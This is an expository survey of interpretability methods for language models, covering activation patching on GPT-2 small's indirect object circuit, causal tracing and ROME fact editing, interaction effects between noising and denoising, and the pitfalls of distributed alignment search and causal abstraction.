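Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. On 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

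A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues mainly measured performance by

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The average was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to probability because the residual stream is a sum, so each component's output adds a certain amount to the logit difference. Adding 2 to a word's logit could raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

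Patching also needs a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information under study. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". With a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted one, M for the chosen component and Y for the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the four runs are:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation. The result is Y(a).
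2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt. The result is Y(a′).
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite M's output with its clean value and let the later layers recompute. This is denoising, and the result is Y(a′, M(a)).
4. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite M's output with its corrupted value. This is noising, and the result is Y(a, M(a′)).

The researcher then repeats the last two runs for every component of interest, such as each of the 144 heads.

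Denoising tests whether a component's clean output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests. Suppose a network's output depends on two components, A and B, each equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| The output is | Clean | Corrupted | A denoised | A noised | Restored by denoising | Lost by noising |
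|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both A and B are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if either A or B is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the average of A and B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who patches two components only one at a time can wrongly conclude that neither matters. This happens with denoising if the output needs both components, and with noising if either one is enough.

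The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation identifies components that handle the language and may miss those involved in factual recall. Patching a component that does the same thing for both prompts has no effect, even if the model's answer depends on it.

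### A circuit of 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting with path patching. In this more selective version of the method, a head's replaced output reaches only chosen later components, which separates the head's direct effect on the answer from effects that pass through other heads. Only a few heads had a large direct effect. Three of them raised the logit difference, and at the end of the sentence these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary".

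Wang and colleagues tested whether these three heads copy names in general by calculating what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers. They then patched the paths into the name movers to find which heads influence where the name movers attend, and did the same for the paths into those heads.

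The resulting circuit has 26 heads and carries out roughly this procedure:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads do the same with help from previous token heads, which record at each position what the word before it was.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
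- The name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.
- Two negative name movers push against the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedges against confident mistakes.

When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They also used the circuit to predict that if the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. After they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another mention of "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. This test is good evidence for the circuit because it uses ordinary text instead of edited activations, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of it without knowing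 the circuit.

The circuit is incomplete, however. For a complete circuit, removing any set of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. A search for the worst sets found some that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original difference. The analysis also kept the MLPs in place but did not explain them, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

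### Tracing a fact to a layer

Causal tracing is a form of denoising in which the corrupted input is the original prompt with random noise added. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to ask where the larger GPT-2 XL stores facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured

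indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that later attention heads copy the result to the end of the sentence.

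They tested this by rewriting facts in the weights of a single MLP layer with a method called ROME. It treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value containing facts about it. To make the table return a new value v for the same key, ROME changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur, and using it limits the disturbance to other facts. On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer achieved 99.6%, although its edits carried over to rephrased questions less than half the time. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence about where a fact was stored.

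### Locating and editing

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. At several layers, it compared each fact's tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit, measured as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

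At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that existing methods edited, but edits within that range still worked.

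ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation that the layer explained therefore probably came from failures at the last layer, and there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation beyond what the layer explained. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject, which is nearly the same task as in causal tracing.

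Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing on the grounds that it measures which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas an editor wants to know which weights to change to get a new answer. The relevant layers can differ because each layer adds to a running total. Suppose layer 18 adds 5 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit that makes layer 6 add 9 to the logit for "Paris" could change the answer without altering layer 18. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, so edits that work at many layers don't contradict their account of those layers.

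The reply protects tracing, but it also means that a successful edit no longer confirms that the researcher has found the right location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location, using methods adapted from chatbot training. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model. They conclude that successful edits give little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour.

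Later work supports Meng and colleagues' finding about token position better than their finding about layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the effects were still strongest at the last token of the subject's name in GPT-J and three newer models, but that the layer depended on how a prompt presented the knowledge. In GPT-J, the effects peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions of rules, and at layers 13 to 15 for particular instances. The layer can also vary for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt. These are only a few examples, and the prompts differ in more than wording, but they contradict a claim that the model stores this fact at layer 16.

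Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to pick a range of layers for each model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer for editing, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the layer matters far more than the individual fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared average tracing effects with editing success across layers and found a correlation of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another. Two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the weaker correlation probably reflects a real difference between locating and editing rather than an error peculiar to tracing.

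### Noise, names and metrics

Random noise is a crude way to remove information, because it gives the model word vectors unlike those in its training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" by "The Colosseum". For facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with replacements, which barely stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, noise gave the weaker result.

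The indirect object task helps explain the difference. On clean sentences, the name mover heads put 58% of their attention on the indirect object. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads switched to the other name and otherwise behaved as before. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the lost logit difference after the name change, but only about half after the noise. The noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removed the information.

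Other choices also affected the results:

- **The metric.** With replaced subjects, measuring probability made the total effect at the last piece of the subject's name 4.33 times that at the middle pieces. Measuring logit difference reduced this to 1.22. Probability can also hide negative components. If corruption has already lowered the right answer's probability to 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03.
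- **The number of layers.** Meng and colleagues had restored the MLPs of several neighbouring layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, this gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers separately.
- **The corrupted words.** Corrupting only the second "John" missed most of the name movers. Corrupting the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every technique.

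Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by replacing words instead of adding noise, and measuring the results with logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference can make a patch that only damages the model look like a partial recovery, because a corrupted prompt often makes the model confident in the wrong answer and the damage can lower that confidence. They suggest checking several metrics.

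Averaging over many prompts can also hide that a component matters only on some of them. If patching a component lowers the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and by nothing on the rest, the average drop is 1, which doesn't occur on any prompt. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the indirect object task as a whole but was involved only in sentences where the repeated name comes first.

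### Backup heads

After identifying the name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once to check that they hadn't missed any. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effects after the knockout and called them backup name movers.

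Backup heads resemble the case in the earlier table where either of two components is enough. Noising a name mover has little effect if a backup takes over, and noising the backup has little effect while the name movers still work, so a researcher who noises heads one at a time could underestimate the importance of both. Testing groups of heads avoids this, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 2¹⁴⁴ possible groups. Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already suspected which heads belonged together.

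They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. When they disabled an attention layer, a later one partly compensated for it. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% in that study. At that rate, a component that normally adds 1 to a logit would appear to add only 0.3, which is usually enough to detect the component but not to estimate its effect accurately.

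### Interaction effects

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a more general account of why noising and denoising disagree. In their notation, the two methods measure

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The pure indirect effect, or PIE, is what denoising measures: how much a component's clean output contributes when everything else receives the corrupted prompt. The natural indirect effect, or NIE, is what noising measures: how much the model loses when only this component's output is corrupted. (Pearl originally used the second name for the first quantity.) The difference between them is the interaction, INT:

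NIE = PIE + INT

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

INT measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the earlier table, it is +1 when the output needs both A and B, −1 when either is enough, and 0 when the output is their average.

The largest gap between PIE and NIE in the indirect object circuit is at L9H9, a name mover (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). Its PIE is 2.575 and its NIE is 0.294, so INT is −2.281. If the logit difference were 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, restoring L9H9 alone in the corrupted run would raise the difference to 2.575, nearly three quarters of the way to the clean value. Corrupting L9H9 alone in the clean run would lower it only to 3.206. Of the 144 heads, L9H9 ranks first by PIE and twelfth by NIE.

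| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

The effect of head L9H6 changes sign between the two methods, so it appears to be the second most helpful head in the model under denoising but one of the most harmful under noising. The values are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across pairs is larger than its average.

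Interactions arise because the residual stream carries other information past the component, and later layers combine the two nonlinearly. For example, suppose that the later layers simply square the total they receive, and that the clean prompt adds 1 through the component and 2 by other routes. The clean output is 3² = 9 and the corrupted output is 0. Denoising the component gives 1² = 1, so PIE is 1. Noising it gives 2² = 4, so NIE is 9 − 4 = 5 and INT is 4. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general formula

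INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation. In the example this is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the later layers only took weighted sums, the curvature would be zero and so would INT.

The formula suggests that noising and denoising should agree best when the two prompts are very similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by each method and compared the rankings. For subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the indirect object task, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they used three new names. The correlation with three new names was 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 XL,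 the correlation was 0.10 on a task about comparing years.

Interactions also affect groups of heads. For two groups A and B,

effect of noising both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + interaction between A and B

Noising the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the other 118 heads alone lowered it by 1.44, so their interaction with the circuit was about −2.5. The other heads help the model while the circuit works and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled. Researchers often judge a circuit by how well the model performs when they disable everything else, and this measure includes the same kind of interaction.

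A method for finding circuits could do well on benchmarks and still misrank heads in a trained model. Researchers often test these methods with Tracr, which compiles a known program directly into a transformer's weights. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so effects usually add up. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 for any component and input.

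### Which effect to report

Because PIE leaves out the interaction, ranking heads by it would exclude eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads from the top 26. Restoring L5H5 in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol can't help the model answer "Mary", because there is no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. L5H5 matters only when the right names are available to the rest of the circuit. NIE puts all nine heads in the top 26, but misranks name movers and some of their backups.

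Choosing more similar prompts doesn't solve this either. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of replacing them, most of the interaction disappeared, but none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26, even by NIE. The swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so those heads detect much of the same information in both prompts.

NIE is useful for finding out what the working model would lose without a head, and PIE for finding out what the head can do on its own. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend also reporting the interaction, since a large one indicates that the head's importance depends on the rest of the model.

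However, the sign of INT does not fully explain why. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. Three of these have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working, even though all four have negative INT, which looks like redundancy. Another backup head, L10H2, has an INT of only −0.07, yet its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are disabled. Wang and colleagues chose backups by the size of their direct effect after the knockout, whether or not that effect had grown, so some of the eight may be minor name movers that were active all along.

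### Patching without a theory of features

Researchers using activation patching must choose the components, the pair of prompts and the metric, but they don't have to assume that features take a particular form, such as directions or curves. The network's architecture defines attention head L9H9, so two researchers with the same model mean the same thing by it, whereas "BERT's plural direction" depends on the data and the method used to find it. Measurements of L9H9 would therefore still hold if the theory of features changed again. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies GPT-2 small's mistakes on this task with sparse features, still uses the 2022 circuit as a point of comparison.

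The measured effect of adding a vector is just as durable, but a claim about grammatical number requires further interpretation, while "the model's answer depends on L9H9" does not. This advantage shrinks when researchers name a component for what it does. Induction heads are named for continuing repeated sequences, but in this circuit their output mainly gives later heads the position of the first "John". "Name mover" likewise describes what three heads do in one kind of sentence.

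Heads might also be the wrong units. If Sharkey is right that a network's basic parts are mechanisms in its weights, one mechanism could be spread over several heads, and one head could contribute to several mechanisms. The patching results would still be true, but a list of 26 heads would be a poor description of how the model works. Even without a new theory of features, some conclusions about which heads matter most needed revision because the interactions in this circuit went unmeasured for years.

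Patching gives strong evidence that a network uses an activation, but much weaker evidence that the activation represents a particular feature. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, say that on mainstream philosophical theories, an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Replacing a head's whole output mainly tests the second condition, and does not show which part of the output had the effect. Researchers can find out by patching only some directions within the output, but they again need a way to choose those directions.

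## Patching subspaces and matching networks to algorithms

Researchers can patch part of a component's output by copying only what lies along one direction or within a subspace of a few directions. If they find such a part for each variable in an algorithm, they have evidence that the network carries out that algorithm.

### Patching along one direction

The experimenter runs the network on a source prompt and a base prompt, which gives the activations h_s and h_b. To patch along a direction v, scaled to length 1, the experimenter replaces the base activation with

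h′ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v

The new activation has the source's reading along v and is otherwise the same as the base activation.

One example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. It has two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. An obvious algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair match and to −1 if they don't, sets B₂ the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" if B₁ equals B₂.

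Suppose one layer of a network holds the two numbers B₁ + B₂ and B₁ − B₂, and the later layers output "yes" if the first number is further from zero than the second.

| First pair | Second pair | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | (2, 0) | yes |
| same | different | (0, 2) | no |
| different | same | (0, −2) | no |
| different | different | (−2, 0) | yes |

The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) identifies B₁, though neither entry does by itself. The reading along v is 1.41 whenever the first pair match and −1.41 whenever they don't. If (2, 0) is the base and (0, −2) is the source, the source's reading is 2.83 lower, so patching along v gives (2, 0) − 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, −2), and the network answers "no". The algorithm also answers "no" if we change B₁ to −1 and leave B₂ at 1.

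Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Over the 16 combinations of base and source, patching along v has an IIA of 100%. Copying the first entry instead gives 50%, which is no better than guessing.

In a real network nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds it by training:

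1. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions k to give the variable under test.
2. A rotation R, random at first, rewrites each activation in new coordinates.
3. For each pair of prompts, the first k coordinates of the source replace those of the base. The result is rotated back, and the remaining layers run.
4. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network more likely to give the algorithm's answer under the same swap. The network's own weights stay fixed.
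5. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

If the IIA is high, researchers say that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that had learned the puzzle with two pairs. No grouping of its individual neurons matched the algorithm, but a rotation revealed a match.

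### The subspace illusion

A patch along a direction v can change the output only if the two prompts' activations differ along v and the later layers respond to changes along v. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) point out that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated components, neither of which the network uses for the task.

Consider a layer with two entries. The first varies with the input, but nothing later reads it, so it is causally disconnected. The second can affect the output, but on ordinary inputs it always has the same value c, so it is dormant. The source activation is (a, c) and the base activation is (b, c). Along the direction v = (cos α, sin α), the readings differ by (a − b) cos α, because the terms in c cancel. The patch therefore gives

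h′ = (b + (a − b) cos²α, c + (a − b) cos α sin α)

The second entry has moved away from c, which never happens on ordinary inputs, and the later layers respond to the change. The shift is zero if v lies along either entry alone. It is largest at 45°, where it equals half of a − b, so the most effective illusory direction weights the two entries equally.

Makelov and colleagues give an example with one more entry. Their network turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs the third entry minus twice the second. Because the second entry is always 0, the output is x and comes only from the third entry. The table shows what happens when the base input is 3 and the source input is 5.

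| Copied from the source | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| third entry | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |
| first entry | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| second entry | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| first and second entries | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| direction (0.71, −0.71, 0) | (4, −1, 3) | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal direction in the last row has the same effect on the output as patching the third entry. But patching the first two entries together, which includes everything along that direction, has no effect. A direction is suspect if patching it has a large effect but patching the whole component that contains it has none.

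Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information to the name movers in layers 9 to 11 about whether to avoid the first or the second name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and seems to play little part in this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

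| Patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| all of the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| residual stream direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A drop of more than 100% means the model tends to prefer the wrong name after the patch. The MLP direction rarely reversed an answer, but Makelov and colleagues argue that its effect is large for one component, since four heads together send the signal.

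They expect such directions to be common. A typical transformer MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to 768 dimensions, so the neurons can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without changing what the MLP writes. The neurons also receive what earlier layers wrote, including the signal about name order, and some combination of neurons can write to almost any direction in the residual stream. An MLP between two communicating components can therefore supply both the disconnected and the dormant part of such a direction, even if it does nothing for the task.

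Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The direction DAS found lowered the logit difference more than the original MLP direction had. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, so this is strong evidence that DAS can succeed at a location that has no role in the task.

The illusion also helps explain Hase and colleagues' finding that editing a fact can work in a layer that does not store it. Makelov and colleagues could switch GPT-2 XL's answer from one fact to another by patching along one direction in an MLP, while patching all the MLP's neurons had a negligible effect. They prove that for any such patch, there is an edit to the MLP's weights, of the kind ROME makes, that gives the same output at that position.

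The residual stream direction is their success case. Removing its disconnected part made little difference, and the S-inhibition heads were the only components whose output along it depended on the order of the names, as expected from the known circuit. The illusion is also harder to produce there because everything that earlier layers send forward at that position must pass through the residual stream, whereas the real signal can bypass a patch in an MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream and checking both whether a direction has an effect and how it produces that effect.

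Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticizes.

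The objection to the definition has some merit, because a direction counts as dormant only relative to a set of inputs. One that is constant across sentences about giving drinks may vary considerably in other text. The objection about training is harder to assess. Makelov and colleagues say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, but also that using more training examples left their results essentially unchanged. Even if both objections are right, the MLP direction is not a good account of how GPT-2 small does this task, because copying all the neurons in that MLP did not change the model's answers.

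### Activations outside the natural range

Illusory directions work by giving the dormant part a value it never has on ordinary inputs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that many interventions produce unnatural activations and examines when this matters.

Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the activation (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough swaps, patching also produces points outside nearly every other shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. They also examined three existing methods: adding a difference between averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder,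 and a version of DAS. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other.

Unnatural activations can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, any change δ with Wδ = 0 has no effect, because W(h + δ) = Wh. An unnatural value is also harmless if later layers respond only to its sign and the sign has not changed. Grant and colleagues stress that harm depends on the claim being made. A change that has no effect on the final output can still mislead a researcher about what an intermediate layer does.

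Their example of a misleading intervention is a small network that computes three units from an activation of four numbers:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds this to the B activations to turn them into A.

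| Activation | Values | Units 1, 2, 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B, first case, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

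The edit changes both answers to "A", so it looks completely successful. In the second case, it works through unit 1, which natural A activations also use. In the first case, it works only through unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The experiment shows that the network can produce "A" through unit 3, but not that it does so without the edit.

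Hidden pathways can also have effects that a researcher doesn't see. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", that depends partly on a number supplied by the context. The network normally switches to "C" when that number exceeds 1.25, but after the edit to the first B activation, it switches when the number exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only contexts with low values would conclude that the edit was safe.

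The proposed remedy adds a second term to the loss that DAS minimizes:

loss = DAS loss + ε × distance(h′, h*)

Here h* is the average of natural activations in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the swap was meant to produce, and ε sets the weight of this term. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε made the patched activations more natural without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, a variant that compares only the dimensions found to matter reduced the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. Its rotations also worked better on classes not seen in training.

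Grant and colleagues say that this lowers the risk of hidden pathways without ruling them out, and that they have no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. Moving activations towards an average also does not guarantee that the network will treat them as typical. In their own example, the average of the two natural A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units are zero, so the network classifies it as "B".

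### Any network, any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation to match activations to an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. It allows any reversible map, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

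- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

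Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are realistic, though they note that some networks violate the second or third. The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a layer with two neurons. Since no two inputs share an activation, a map can send the activation for input 1 to the coordinates (1, 1), the activation for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Either coordinate then identifies the input. Because the input determines the value of every variable in an algorithm, the first coordinate can stand for any variable in any algorithm.

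Suppose an experimenter copies the first coordinate from input 17 into a run on input 42. The result is (17, 42), which no input produces, so the map can send it back to any unused activation. If the algorithm outputs "no" after this swap, the map sends (17, 42) to an activation that makes the network output "no". The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists, and there are always enough left over because a countable set of inputs cannot use up the points of a continuous space. Doing the same for every pair of inputs gives an IIA of 100%.

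The network contributes almost nothing to this result, because the map acts as a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. This works only because swapping creates activations that the network doesn't produce on real inputs. If the network had produced (17, 42) on a real input, the map's output for it would already have been fixed.

A rotation does not have this freedom. Once R is fixed, simple arithmetic determines the value of every swapped activation, and the network's weights determine the answer. Sutter and colleagues say, without proof, that the problem does not arise for linear maps. Linearity probably does not fully prevent it in practice, because DAS uses linear maps and Makelov and colleagues still got it to find an effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

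Sutter and colleagues also showed that complicated maps can be learned in practice. They used a reversible neural network as the map and applied it to Pythia language models of several sizes. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names in an indirect object sentence come in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". With the non-linear map, IIA was 100% on models with random weights. This goes further than the theorem, because an untrained model cannot do the task. The result resembles the earlier finding that a probe can detect sentiment in a BERT model with random weights, but it involves interventions, which many researchers had adopted to avoid the weaknesses of probes.

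In a model with 410 million parameters, the non-linear map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, even before the model had begun to learn the task. With a rotation, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. The rotation therefore seems to reflect more faithfully what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that even a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task.

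The dilemma in the paper's title is that a map restricted to rotations may miss information the network stores in another form, while allowing any map makes success meaningless. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and, as Sutter and colleagues point out, never settled it.

### Generalization as the test

The theorem has a precedent in philosophy. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition of "implementing a program", almost any physical object implements almost any program. Geiger and colleagues treat the new theorem as a stronger version of this argument and accept its conclusion. They hold that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map connects the two, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such map gives a good explanation.

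They illustrate the difference with a circuit that solves the puzzle with two pairs. The circuit compares the first pair, ignores the result, and computes the answer from all four items in a single step. A suitable map still matches this circuit to the algorithm that makes two separate comparisons. But to imitate a change in the first comparison, an experimenter would have to replace the function that computes the answer. Most people would say that the circuit does not use the algorithm.

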